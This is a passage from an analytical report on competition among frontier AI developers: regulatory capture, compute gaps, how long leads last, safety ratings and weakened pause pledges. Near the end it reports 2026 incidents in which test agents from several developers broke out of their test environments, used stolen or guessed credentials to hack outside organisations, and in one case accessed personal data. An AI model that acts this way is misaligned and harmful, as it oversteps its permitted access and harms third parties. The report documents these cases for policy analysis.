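| $16 million per firm | Closed | $9 million | $59 million |
| 10% of each firm's profit | $1.8 million | $18 million | $54 million |
| $3 million per firm, small firms exempt | $2 million | $17 million | $57 million |

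The large firm wants a rule that costs just enough to put its small rivals out of business. It doesn't want a cheaper rule, which every firm would survive, or a proportional cost, which would also leave the small firms in business. If the rule costs $6 million, the large firm supports it but the medium firm opposes it.

If the law exempts the small firms, the large firm loses $3 million and gets nothing in return. So an incumbent that supports a law with a generous exemption is probably not trying to bankrupt the exempt companies. It could still be trying to burden a medium-sized rival, or it could expect its rivals to outgrow the exemption.

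Macedoni and Weinberger (2024), in *Lobbying for Regulations*, built this mechanism into a model of a whole economy and tested its predictions on American lobbying. Their example is a 2009 law that gave the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authority over tobacco. Philip Morris, which makes Marlboro and dominates the industry, supported the law while smaller cigarette makers opposed it, and critics called it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act".

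To see whether this was typical, Macedoni and Weinberger analysed over 20,000 lobbying reports that mentioned specific regulatory costs. They classified a sample by hand as for or against stricter rules, then trained software to classify the rest, which it did with 86–87% accuracy. Among firms with similar amounts of capital, one at the 75th percentile of sales was 12 percentage points more likely to support stricter rules than one at the 25th. The relationship was strongest in concentrated industries and where compliance costs were mostly fixed, as the theory predicts. Klement notes in *Companies don’t always oppose regulation* that about two thirds of the reports with a clear position favoured regulation.

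Large firms might also support rules to influence the details, advertise their quality or improve their reputation. Macedoni and Weinberger tested for these motives using data on lobbying budgets, research spending and ratings of social responsibility, and the effect of firm size remained. They also found that more small firms closed in industries where regulation increased, but warn that this doesn't prove regulation was the cause.

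We can't tell from an average difference of 12 points why a particular AI company supports a particular rule. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' race model, the leader has another selfish motive for supporting a rule that binds everyone, because the rule stops laggards from catching up by cutting corners. A company that fears a catastrophe would support the same rule. The kinds of rules a company supports are better evidence of its motive. If it wants to raise rivals' costs, it should prefer rules with fixed costs and narrow exemptions, and have little enthusiasm for rules whose costs grow with its own size.

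Macedoni and Weinberger also found that, among firms of the same size, those with more capital tended to oppose regulation. A chemical company may have to rebuild a plant to meet a new standard. Frontier developers have spent enormous sums on data centres, but most safety rules don't require rebuilding them. But even a rich developer might fight a rule that left many chips idle for months.

### Data protection in Europe

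The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), enforced since 25 May 2018, restricts what companies can do with personal data. Fines can reach 4% of a company's worldwide revenue. Like many AI rules, the GDPR applies to software, imposes paperwork and leaves companies unsure of what counts as compliance.

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, studied the companies that supply websites with advertising, visitor counts and other services. They scanned more than 27,000 popular websites repeatedly during 2018, connecting as if from France, and recorded which suppliers each one used. A week after enforcement of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) began, the average number of suppliers per website had fallen from about 14.5 to 12.4. Three quarters of that drop came within two days of the enforcement deadline, which makes causes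 other than the GDPR unlikely.

The websites mostly dropped small suppliers. Sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor, and dropped one of the two, kept Google 98.9% of the time. To measure concentration, Johnson and colleagues squared each supplier's percentage market share and added the results, so a monopoly scores 10,000 and ten equal suppliers score 1,000. The score rose by 17%, from 146 to 171, which is equivalent to going from about 68 equal suppliers to about 58. Google and Facebook accounted for the whole increase, and without them concentration would have fallen by 6%.

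Fixed costs may not be the main reason regulation favours large firms. Johnson and colleagues suggest that websites kept large suppliers because those suppliers had better products or seemed less likely to cause legal trouble. If businesses choose AI models for the same reasons, exempting small developers from paperwork won't be enough to protect them. Customers worried about legal trouble may still prefer a supplier that has passed an audit, and the exemption might even put them off.

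By the end of 2018, 27 weeks after the deadline, overall concentration was back to where it had been, though it was still 6.3% higher in advertising, the category that regulators watched most closely. The recovery is harder to interpret than the initial drop, because websites had been adding suppliers for years and would probably have kept doing so without the law. Regulators issued no fines in this industry until the end of 2020, and the large suppliers might have kept their gains under stricter enforcement. In the small market for privacy-compliance tools, use more than doubled and concentration rose by 56%, which fits the worry that a few sellers will dominate compliance software for AI.

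A study of phone apps found much larger effects. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) analysed data on 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019 and concluded that the GDPR drove out about a third of the available apps and halved the number of new ones in the following quarters. They also modelled how people choose apps and how developers decide whether to launch them, and estimated that the law cut consumer surplus (the value users get beyond what they pay) by about a third.

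Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) objected that the analysis had no control group of similar apps that the law didn't affect. Without one, the study can't separate the law's effect from everything else that happened to Google's store in 2018, and they think it probably overestimates how many apps the law drove out. The main figures also count apps instead of companies, so they don't show whether small developers suffered more than large ones. The fall in new apps matters most for the dispute about AI, because counts of firms that closed leave out companies that never started.

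### Drug approval in the United States

Drug regulation is a closer comparison, because some proposals for AI would also require a company to prove that a product is safe before selling it. American law has required a safety review of new drugs since 1938 and, since 1962, proof that they work. Both the trials and the wait for approval are expensive.

Thomas (1990), in *Regulation and Firm Size*, estimated how FDA rules affected drug companies with different research budgets. Drug research might have become less productive even without the rules, so Thomas used the trend in British productivity to estimate what would have happened in the United States. The smaller American companies suffered "devastating reductions in research productivity". The largest apparently benefited, because less competition meant more sales. The theory of raising rivals' costs predicts this pattern, but the pattern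 doesn't show that the large companies had asked for the rules. The estimate also depends on Britain being a good comparison, and Britain had drug regulations of its own.

Large drug companies could also move some of their research abroad, which would have been harder for a small company. A large AI developer might similarly release a model first where the rules are lightest.

Approval can favour established companies even if the regulator doesn't want it to. A regulator reviews a product until it knows enough to decide, and it may decide sooner when it has reviewed the company's products before. In AI, a leading developer might wait two months for approval while a newcomer waited six, because the agency had already seen five of the leader's models. An open-ended review could therefore widen the leader's advantage, whereas a fixed waiting period would delay rich and poor developers equally.

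### Which firms spend the most on compliance

If small firms always bore the heaviest burden, the share of their spending that went to compliance would fall steadily as they grew. Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic tested this in *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, using detailed data on jobs in American workplaces from 2002 to 2014. They worked out how much of each occupation's work was regulatory compliance and added up the wages for it. By their narrowest measure, those wages made up 1.34% of the average firm's wage bill.

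The share of wages that firms spend on compliance rises with size at first, then falls. In the published version of their paper, Trebbi and Zhang report that this share is 47% greater for firms with around 500 employees than for the smallest firms, and 18% greater than for the largest. If the smallest firms spent 1% of their wages on compliance, those with 500 employees would spend about 1.5% and the largest about 1.25%. The largest firms therefore spend a slightly larger share than the smallest, contrary to the simple version of the Little Tech argument.

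The Regulatory Review's *Estimating the Impact of Regulation on Business* lists three possible reasons: fixed costs, rules that vary with firm size, and uneven enforcement. Fixed costs explain why the share falls from medium to large firms. Exemptions and lighter enforcement would explain why the smallest firms spend so little. If so, the figures support the reply that exemptions protect small companies, but also suggest that they shift the heaviest burden to mid-sized firms. In AI, that would be a company just large enough to lose its exemption, which might also be the most likely to challenge the leaders.

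The wage measure leaves out fees for outside lawyers and consultants. Trebbi and colleagues cite surveys in which outside advisers account for only 2.8% of compliance costs in finance and 8.7% in manufacturing, but small firms may rely on such advisers more than average. The measure also leaves out delays, products that firms gave up on, and firms that a rule prevented from starting.

### Firms that stay small to avoid a rule

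Exempting small firms from a rule gives them a reason to stay small. In France, a firm that reaches 50 employees must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of its payroll, create a health and safety committee and appoint a union representative. France has unusually many firms just below that size, a pattern not seen in the United States.

The share of French firms that innovate also drops sharply just below the threshold, and firms there respond to rising demand for their products with less innovation than other firms do. A new product is worth less to a firm with 48 employees if its success would bring new obligations. Economists who fitted a model to these data estimated that the rules reduce innovation across the French economy by 5.7% and welfare by the equivalent of at least 2.2% of consumption.

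AI developers would probably be more willing to stay below a computing threshold than a revenue threshold. A developer whose revenue doubles every year grows from $499 million to $510 million in less than two weeks, so it is unlikely to turn away customers to avoid an audit. Making a training run slightly smaller is easier. If performance grows with the square root of computing power, a run 10% below the threshold loses only about 5% of its performance. Some developers that are behind may therefore stop just short of a computing threshold or put more effort into methods that need less computation, while a leader already well past the threshold has no reason to hold back.

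Whether staying below a threshold matters for safety depends on what the threshold measures. In France, the lost growth brings no safety benefit, because hiring a fiftieth employee isn't dangerous. An AI developer that stayed below a threshold would be doing what the law intended if models above it were more dangerous. If the threshold were a poor measure of danger, developers would lose some performance for no benefit, or build equally dangerous models that the law didn't cover.

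### Where the comparison with the AI race breaks down

The studies of data protection and drug regulation mostly compare large firms with much smaller ones. They suggest that a well-funded AI developer could follow an expensive rule without losing ground to a start-up that also had to follow it. But a leading developer's strongest competitors are other frontier developers, which can afford the same lawyers and testers. Google's gains over small advertising companies therefore provide little evidence about whether Anthropic could follow a rule and stay ahead of OpenAI.

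These rules also applied to foreign companies that wanted to sell in the same market. American websites with European visitors had to follow the GDPR, and foreign drug makers needed FDA approval to sell in the United States. None of the studies tests what happens when the leader obeys a rule and an equally strong rival abroad ignores it, the situation in which the race models predict the greatest danger to the leader.

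Market share, entry and innovation don't measure safety either. Thomas estimated how productive drug research was, not how many patients the FDA saved from harmful drugs. NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations* reports that the GDPR reduced the number of apps but also made them less intrusive, which was the law's purpose. A rule can both help large firms and protect the public. For AI, driving out competitors would also directly affect the risk of disaster, but the race models differ on whether it would raise or lower that risk. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, having fewer developers usually reduces the risk, while in Polborn's, going from three to two can increase it.

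The large suppliers' overall gain in market share after the GDPR disappeared within 27 weeks. An economist studying ordinary competition could reasonably call that temporary, but an advantage of that length could decide a race between AI developers whose leads are only a few months long.

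## How long a lead greater resources have bought

In many of the race models, a leader can be careful without being overtaken if it is far enough ahead. Real AI developers have rarely been far ahead, and even those with ten times the computing power of their rivals have usually led by less than a year.

### How unequal the developers are

Some frontier developers have several times as much computing power as others. PodRocket, citing figures from Epoch AI, puts Google's share of AI computing power at about 25%, Meta's and OpenAI's at 11% each, and Anthropic's at 6%. These figures are second-hand, but Epoch AI's *Our latest work* also ranks Google first in April 2026, thanks to chips Google designs itself.

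A second group of developers has a tenth of the frontier developers' resources, or less. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times more on compute in 2025 than the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, and OpenAI spent even more. Some Chinese developers may have more chips than official figures show. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* describes trade records consistent with smugglers moving more than $3 billion worth of chips into China through Malaysia.

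Start-ups that train their own models have even fewer resources. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) report in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that OpenAI needed at least $4.6 million of computing to train GPT-3 in 2020, and up to $100 million for GPT-4 in 2023. A start-up with $1 million for a training run therefore has about a hundredth of what a frontier developer spent three years ago. According to Epoch AI, frontier developers will soon have data centres that cost tens of billions of dollars each.

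The final training run is only part of the cost, because AI companies use most of their compute for experiments. According to Epoch AI, research is the main reason these companies don't yet make a profit. Richer developers also pay more for staff. A junior researcher earns about $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, a Chinese developer.

### How long leads have lasted

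The Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of many tests into a single score for each model. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, GPT-4 topped the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, and the lead changed hands 17 times between then and the middle of 2026. The median stay at the top in that period was about seven weeks, and the longest, by OpenAI's o1, was just over three months. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was in first place.

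A seven-week lead is shorter than the 60-to-90-day wait Amodei has suggested. A leader that stopped all work for that long while its rivals continued would often lose first place.

The seven-week figure is for a single model, so a company that replaces its own leading model stays in front longer. Some changes of leader may also be noise. Epoch AI gives OpenAI's GPT-5.5 a score of 158.2, with an uncertainty range of 155.4 to 165.8, which includes the scores of several rival models.

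Leads over the second group are longer. Most measurements use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because many of the best ones come from Chinese companies with less compute. In October 2025, Epoch AI found that open-weight models were three months behind the best closed models on average. It estimated a gap of four months for the first months of 2026.

Newer estimates of the lag in particular fields are longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at about seven months in visual reasoning in September 2026, and at six to seven months in cyber capabilities in October. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated a cyber lag of four to seven months for GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from June 2026, down from six to ten months for earlier models. But its American counterpart, CAISI, rated GLM-5.2 significantly less capable in cyber than the strongest closed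 American models. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models, whether open or closed, have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

The four-month figure probably understates how much time a leader has. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the blogger scaling01, distinguishes backward-looking gaps from forward-looking ones. A backward-looking gap is the time since the leader was as good as the laggard is now. A forward-looking gap is the time until the laggard will be as good as the leader is now, which is how long the leader could pause before losing its place. On the Epoch index, the four-month lag amounts to 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. If open-weight models also gain about a point a month, they will need eight months to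 cover those 8 points, not four.

A second index has the same ambiguity. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) calculated that GLM-5.2's score of 51 matched that of a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model had already scored 60.

Public tests may also make trailing developers look closer to the lead than they are, since developers can tune a model to do well on them. *How far behind are open models* compares public and private tests and concludes that the public ones underestimate the gap by almost a factor of two. Some of the outside companies that run open models for the private tests do so badly, which may explain part of that difference.

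### What a compute advantage should be worth

We can compare these lags with what unequal budgets alone would produce. Suppose two developers use the same methods and neither changes the amount of compute it uses. Better algorithms multiply what each can do with that compute by *g* every year. If the leader has *R* times as much compute, the laggard can match the leader's current model after

$$t = \frac{\ln R}{\ln g}$$

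years, because that is when *g*ᵗ reaches *R*.

Estimates of *g* vary. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) uses 2.8, from an earlier study of language models. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) estimates that shared progress made compute 7.5 times as effective between early 2023 and late 2024. That is an average of about 3.5 times a year, though nearly all of the gain came in the first half of the period.

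In the last column of the table, budgets are no longer fixed. Gundlach and colleagues cite a fivefold yearly increase in the compute used to train the largest models between 2010 and 2022. If the laggard's compute grows that fast, it reaches the leader's current level much sooner, even though the leader still has *R* times as much.

| Leader's compute advantage | Lead at *g* = 3 | Lead at *g* = 6 | Lead at *g* = 3 if both also use five times more compute each year |
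|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 8 months | 5 months | 3 months |
| 4 times | 1.3 years | 9 months | 6 months |
| 10 times | 2.1 years | 1.3 years | 10 months |
| 100 times | 4.2 years | 2.6 years | 1.7 years |

If budgets are fixed in dollars, cheaper chips also shorten the lead. Gundlach and colleagues assume that hardware improves 1.4-fold a year. At that rate, and with their *g* of 2.8, a tenfold advantage gives a lead of 1.7 years.

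The observed lags are shorter than nearly all of these figures for a tenfold advantage. With growing budgets, a four-month lag corresponds to only about a 2.5-fold advantage, so laggards with a tenth of the leaders' compute would have to get about four times as much out of each unit of it. If the true lag is eight months, they would need to get only about 1.6 times as much.

### Why laggards catch up sooner

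Laggards can copy what leaders discover. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before it answers, several other developers followed within months, some using several times less compute. Epoch AI also describes how a small group of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Just knowing that a method works helps laggards, because they can then concentrate their effort on it.

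Published research and staff who change jobs spread methods too. But rich developers read the papers of poor ones and hire their researchers, so these routes make up for less of the gap in compute than they would if only poor developers benefited. Copying also takes time, since even a rival that understood a new method on the day of its release might need three months to train a model with it.

Distillation, in which a developer trains its model on answers collected from a stronger one, helps laggards more than leaders. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot, of doing this with Claude. Epoch AI reports that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words) from Claude, whereas about 4 billion are enough to distil DeepSeek's R1 model.

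Smaller models lose more in distillation. R1 answered 97% of the questions correctly on a mathematics test and 72% on a test of advanced science. A distilled model with nearly as many active parameters scored 94% and 62%, but one with a twenty-fifth as many scored 84% and 34%. A developer that tested its distilled model only on mathematics could therefore wrongly conclude that it had caught up.

Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation makes a tenfold gap in compute several times smaller without closing it. An effect of roughly that size is needed to explain a four-month lag.

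Rivals can distil a model only if they can use it. A leader that keeps a new model private during three months of safety tests also keeps rivals from training on its answers, so the delay may shorten its lead by less than three months. A company that publishes its model's parameters, as Meta did with Llama 2 in 2023, lets others use the model without paying to train it.

### Whether small budgets converge on large ones

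Gundlach and colleagues argue that money will eventually buy very little advantage. They compare two developers that both start with $1,000 to spend on training. One always spends $1,000 on its latest model, and the other multiplies its spending by about 3.6 every year. Both benefit from cheaper chips and better algorithms. A model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next word, depends on its effective compute *C*:

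$$L = 1.7 + 1070\,C^{-0.155}$$

Each tenfold increase in compute cuts the part of a model's loss above 1.7 by about 30%, so each further improvement of the same size takes more compute. On these numbers, the gap in loss between the two developers peaks at about 0.20 after 3.3 years and falls to 0.09 after ten years. By then the richer developer is spending over 300,000 times as much as the other.

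However, the lead in time keeps growing. In the same equations, the developer with the fixed budget matches its rival's fifth-year model after 9.7 years and its tenth-year model after 19.3. A leader could therefore have more and more time to study its models, even as its advantage in loss shrank. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that a safety-minded organisation could use this time for safety research before others get the same capabilities.

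Their own data are mixed. The best models that cost users between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens had moved much closer to the best models overall by 2025, but when they compared models by size, the gap seemed steady or growing.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group, narrows the claim. It proves that the gap always closes on a measure with a maximum, such as the percentage of questions a model gets right. On a measure without a maximum, the gap generally closes only if the measure grows extremely slowly, more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute.

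Their example is the length of the tasks a model can finish. Suppose a task has many steps, and a single error ruins it. If a laggard makes an error in 1% of steps and a leader in 0.1%, the laggard has an even chance of finishing a task of about 69 steps, and the leader one of about 690. If both cut their error rates tenfold, the laggard finishes the 69-step task 93% of the time and the leader 99%, so they are almost equal on that task. But the laggard now has an even chance of finishing a task of about 690 steps, and the leader one of about 6,900, so the gap between those lengths has grown tenfold.

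Pilz and colleagues emphasise how advances in efficiency help the leader. Better algorithms and cheaper chips let a small developer reproduce last year's best model, but they also let a large developer build a better one. The large developer is therefore first to reach new capabilities, including dangerous ones, unless performance hits a ceiling. It may also gain more from each advance, because some methods save more compute in larger models. Leaders also share less than they used to. OpenAI published the details of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost nothing about how it built GPT-4.

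Both arguments can be right about the same race. If the prize goes to whoever first builds a system of a certain power, the leader wins it even if everyone else can build one later. But if such a system is also dangerous, the leader's caution protects people only until the other developers build one too.

### Automated research

AI systems that do AI research could make leads longer. A frontier developer can run more copies of better models on its own research than its rivals can, which could widen the gap in capability even if the gap in compute stayed the same. Suppose a leader with ten times its rival's compute improves its efficiency 4.5-fold each year, while the rival manages threefold and can't copy the leader's improvements. The leader starts 2.1 years ahead, and two years later its lead has grown to 2.8 years.

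This happens only if the leader keeps the benefit to itself. If it sells access to the same models, everyone's research speeds up. When *g* rises from 3 to 6 for both developers, the lead from a tenfold advantage shrinks from 2.1 years to 1.3. AI researchers would also have to wait for experiments to run, which would limit the gain for everyone, though less for a developer with plenty of compute.

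In April 2026, Epoch AI thought automated research had produced noticeable gains at most, but expected much larger gains within a few years. Public results up to mid-2026 show no developer steadily widening its lead, and the leader on the index still changes every few weeks. This is evidence against a large effect so far, but it is weaker evidence about models that developers use only internally, where such an effect would probably appear first.

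### Spending and rank

Among the frontier developers, more compute has not reliably meant a better model. The table sets the second-hand shares of computing power beside the scores Epoch AI gives to models from early 2026:

| Developer | Share of AI computing power | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 25% | Gemini 3.1 Pro (February) | 156.6 |
| OpenAI | 11% | GPT-5.5 (April) | 158.2 |
| Meta | 11% | Muse Spark (April) | 155.1 |
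| Anthropic | 6% | Claude Opus 4.7 (April) | 156.2 |

Google had about four times Anthropic's share, which by the earlier calculation should give it a lead of at least six months, but their models scored less than half a point apart. Meta had nearly twice Anthropic's share, yet Muse Spark scored slightly below Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released two months earlier. Google and Meta also use their chips for search, advertising and social networks, so their shares overstate what they put into building models.

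Estimates for individual models avoid that problem but are very uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4 used 5 × 10²⁶ operations, though it marks this figure as speculative. GPT-5 came out a month later and scored 2.6 points higher with an estimated 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations, about an eighth as many.

In December 2025, five months after xAI released Grok 4, the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3.2, which scored one point lower with less than a hundredth of Grok 4's estimated training compute. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, that would explain a factor of only about 1.5 over those five months. Either DeepSeek used its compute much better, perhaps with help from other companies' models, or xAI used its own badly, or the estimate for Grok 4 is wrong.

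DeepSeek's best-known success was R1, which it released in January 2025. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* calls R1 the first really capable open reasoning model and dates its release to four months after o1's preview. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about a tenth of o1's training compute, but thinks many claims about how cheaply DeepSeek built it are exaggerated. Training figures also leave out earlier experiments.

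Every model that has topped Epoch AI's index since 2023 has come from the United States. Mertens and colleagues' study of 809 models helps explain why a small budget can get a developer close to the frontier but not past it. They compared models' scores on a test of knowledge and reasoning with their training compute, release date and developer. Compute explained 80–90% of performance at the frontier, but methods mattered far more below it. Some developers needed up to 61 times less compute than others for the same result. Even within one company, a model at the 90th percentile of compute efficiency was 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th.

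Those results cover models released up to March 2025 and leave out reasoning models such as o1 and R1. For several large closed models, Mertens and colleagues had to rely on an outside website's guesses. The figure they used for GPT-4.5 is about eight times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. When they dropped those models, scale was still the main factor at the frontier.

### What the indices leave out

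Public indices can measure only models that someone has been able to test. Epoch AI's list includes Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician, but marks it as unreleased and gives it no score. Measured leads also depend on which date is used for each model. The list gives OpenAI's o3 a publication date in December 2024 and a release date in April 2025, a four-month gap that is as long as the average lag of open-weight models. A developer that spends months testing a model before release will look less far ahead than it is, so careful developers may have longer leads than the indices suggest.

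A single score also hides differences between skills. GPT-6 Astra topped the Epoch index in September 2026 but did not lead in software engineering, which is probably a better guide than the overall score to how much a model can speed up AI research. The score also doesn't reflect how many copies of a model its developer can run at once. Two companies with equally good models could progress at very different rates if one had four times as many chips.

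## How well-funded developers have treated safety in practice

More computing power hasn't reliably given frontier developers better models or better safety ratings. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), seven experts graded nine developers on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June. One of the experts, Robert Trager, also co-wrote several of the race models described earlier. Scores use the US grade-point scale, in which an A is worth 4, a C 2 and an F 0.

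| Developer | Resources | Score | Published safety framework | Answered the index's survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 6% of AI computing power | 2.66 | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | 11% | 2.28 | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 25% (all of Google) | 2.01 | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | 11% | 1.32 | Yes | Yes |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | Under a tenth of Anthropic's 2025 spending on compute | 0.88 | No | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | Part of one of China's largest technology companies | 0.87 | No | No |
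| xAI | Trained Grok 4 with perhaps eight times GPT-5's compute | 0.65 | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek | Trained V3.2 with perhaps a hundredth of Grok 4's compute | 0.47 | No | No |
| Mistral | A French start-up | 0.33 | Not a full one | No |

The four highest scores all went to rich American companies, while Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral, which have far less to spend, got a D− or worse. A developer may need money to get a good rating, but having money doesn't guarantee one. Google has about four times as much computing power as Anthropic but scored lower, and xAI, which is also rich, scored below Z.ai.

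Developers' safety ratings can also change faster than their resources. In about half a year, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Meta had published a more detailed safety framework. Both companies could afford a meaningful safety team, but the reviewers found no evidence that xAI had one.

The index probably exaggerates the effect of size. Some indicators reward things that cost money, such as paying outsiders to find flaws or running trials to see how much a model helps people do harm. Others reward openness. According to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the survey and have the four lowest scores. Answering is itself an indicator, and the graders used the answers as evidence for other indicators, though a company may also stay silent because it has little to report. Another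 indicator, whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement against building superintelligence, measures agreement with the Future of Life Institute more than it measures careful testing.

Mistral told the news agency AFP that the index doesn't suit its approach, which is to publish models that anyone can download and modify. The three Chinese developers publish open models too. Nearly all the developers with small budgets in this sample favour open models, so it's unclear from the scores whether small budgets or open models lowered their ratings.

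Even the best-funded developers did badly on existential safety, the part of the index most directly about the risk of disaster. Anthropic and OpenAI got a D+, Google DeepMind got a D, and the other six, including Meta and xAI, failed. Nobody yet knows how to keep a highly capable system under control, so perhaps no developer could have earned an A, however much it spent. But the graders also looked at whether a company had a strategy and monitored its own systems, and Meta and xAI could have paid for both.

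### Safety frameworks and who can overrule them

A written safety framework costs very little compared with training a frontier model, so DeepSeek could presumably afford one. It hasn't published one, and the reason may have more to do with law than money. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published fuller frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached. The laws that set those deadlines apply mainly to large developers and the largest models.

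A safety framework does not necessarily stop a developer from releasing a dangerous model. xAI has no procedure that ties its release decisions to whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. OpenAI's leaders can overrule the company's Safety Advisory Group, and it is unclear who at Google DeepMind could halt a release without its executives' agreement. Anthropic's framework got the highest grade (B−), partly because it commits the company to outside audits, but the reviewers still wanted numerical thresholds in place of vague ones. A developer's size is therefore a much better guide to whether it has a framework than to whether that framework could stop a release.

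### Promises to pause that depend on rivals

Anthropic once committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company rolled back the commitment in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

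The argument for such a clause is that if a careful company stops alone, less careful ones keep going and set the pace. The clause also resembles the result of the moratorium model, in which a leader pauses by itself only if it is far enough ahead. But real leads are short. Only one model stayed at the top of Epoch AI's index for three months between February 2024 and mid-2026, so if "significant" means three months, a company with this clause would almost never have had to pause.

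If every frontier developer adopted the same clause, it would bind at most one of them at any time, and usually none. It would therefore constrain developers least in a close race, where many of the race models predict the most danger.

The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had, like Anthropic, weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally, and that some had made those promises conditional on what competitors do. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the voluntary system is eroding before governments have built a durable replacement.

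The same companies have also said they would support a joint slowdown. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing within days of each other, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause as well. But the Future of Life Institute points out that the offers would take effect only if several well-funded companies, including Chinese ones, stopped at the same time under identical and verifiable terms. None of the three developers offered to go first, or said what would trigger a pause or who would decide when to end it.

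Fudenberg and Koh's model gives some reason to take conditional offers seriously. If each firm slows down only when it expects the other to, a promise of "we will if they will" could be enough to slow both, provided both know when it applies. Without an agreed trigger, each can keep waiting for the other.

### Accidents that money did not prevent

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw to break into Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents were trying to complete tests of their hacking skills, and an internal research model did most of the damage. OpenAI had seen warning signs weeks earlier. Its investigation also found evidence that its training may have reinforced the behaviour, because agents increasingly learned to probe and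 exploit their surroundings during one training run.

Three other large developers then disclosed similar accidents, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Anthropic said on 30 July that Claude had hacked three organisations. Meta disclosed on 5 August that Muse had hacked another company during a test by an outside firm, Irregular. In September, after an inquiry from the *Wall Street Journal*, Google reported that Gemini had broken into three companies in May, in one case by guessing passwords.

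Several of these accidents had causes that a company could have checked for without a frontier budget, such as a test machine left connected to the internet. Meta blamed a misconfiguration that let its model reach the internet. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) describes a similar mistake that Anthropic disclosed in the filing. A testing partner had left the internet connected despite instructions to disconnect it, and four models reached real computer systems in sessions of 10 to 34 hours. One of them found a stored password, gained control of a third party's system and accessed someone's personal data.

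The Meta and Anthropic cases also point to a risk when developers share outside evaluators, because an evaluator with several clients can spread a faulty setup among them as easily as it spreads expertise.

These accidents are not good evidence that large developers are more careless than small ones. A weaker model might have been unable to break into anything. Large developers also run far more tests and may look harder for accidents afterwards. Anthropic found its three victims by reviewing 141,000 test runs. At that rate, a developer with only 1,000 runs would expect 0.02 victims, so having none would be almost no evidence that it was careful.

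Rich developers can also decide to spend less time on testing. In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups days to test new models, instead of the months they once had. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient. Automation can make some tests faster, but it doesn't help much with dangers that people discover only after using a model for weeks. The Future of Life Institute also asked OpenAI to assess the risks of internal use before giving most of its staff access to a model, instead of afterwards.

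### The slowdowns of 2026

After the break-ins, OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies that had made the most progress against rivals in the Epoch index, both stopped some of their work. Most of it was reinforcement learning (RL), the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results. Agents often need tools for those tasks, such as a way to run code, and the same tools can help them escape.

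| Developer | Date | What stopped | For how long | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | June | Access to its newest models, by government order | About 18 days | The government lifted the order |
| OpenAI | July–August | RL training of its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | GPT-6 Astra, early September |
| OpenAI | Until 28 August | Its largest planned RL run, for later versions of Astra | At most about five and a half weeks after the breach became public | The run restarted |
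| Anthropic | Announced 31 August | Some RL training | Several weeks | Claude Opus 5.5, 22 September |
| OpenAI | 20 September–1 October | RL training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | Training resumed without internet access |
| OpenAI | Late September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Cancelled | GPT-6.2 Astra, 17 November |
| Anthropic | Disclosed before its November stock market debut | First stage of training for a new base model | More than a month | See the next row |
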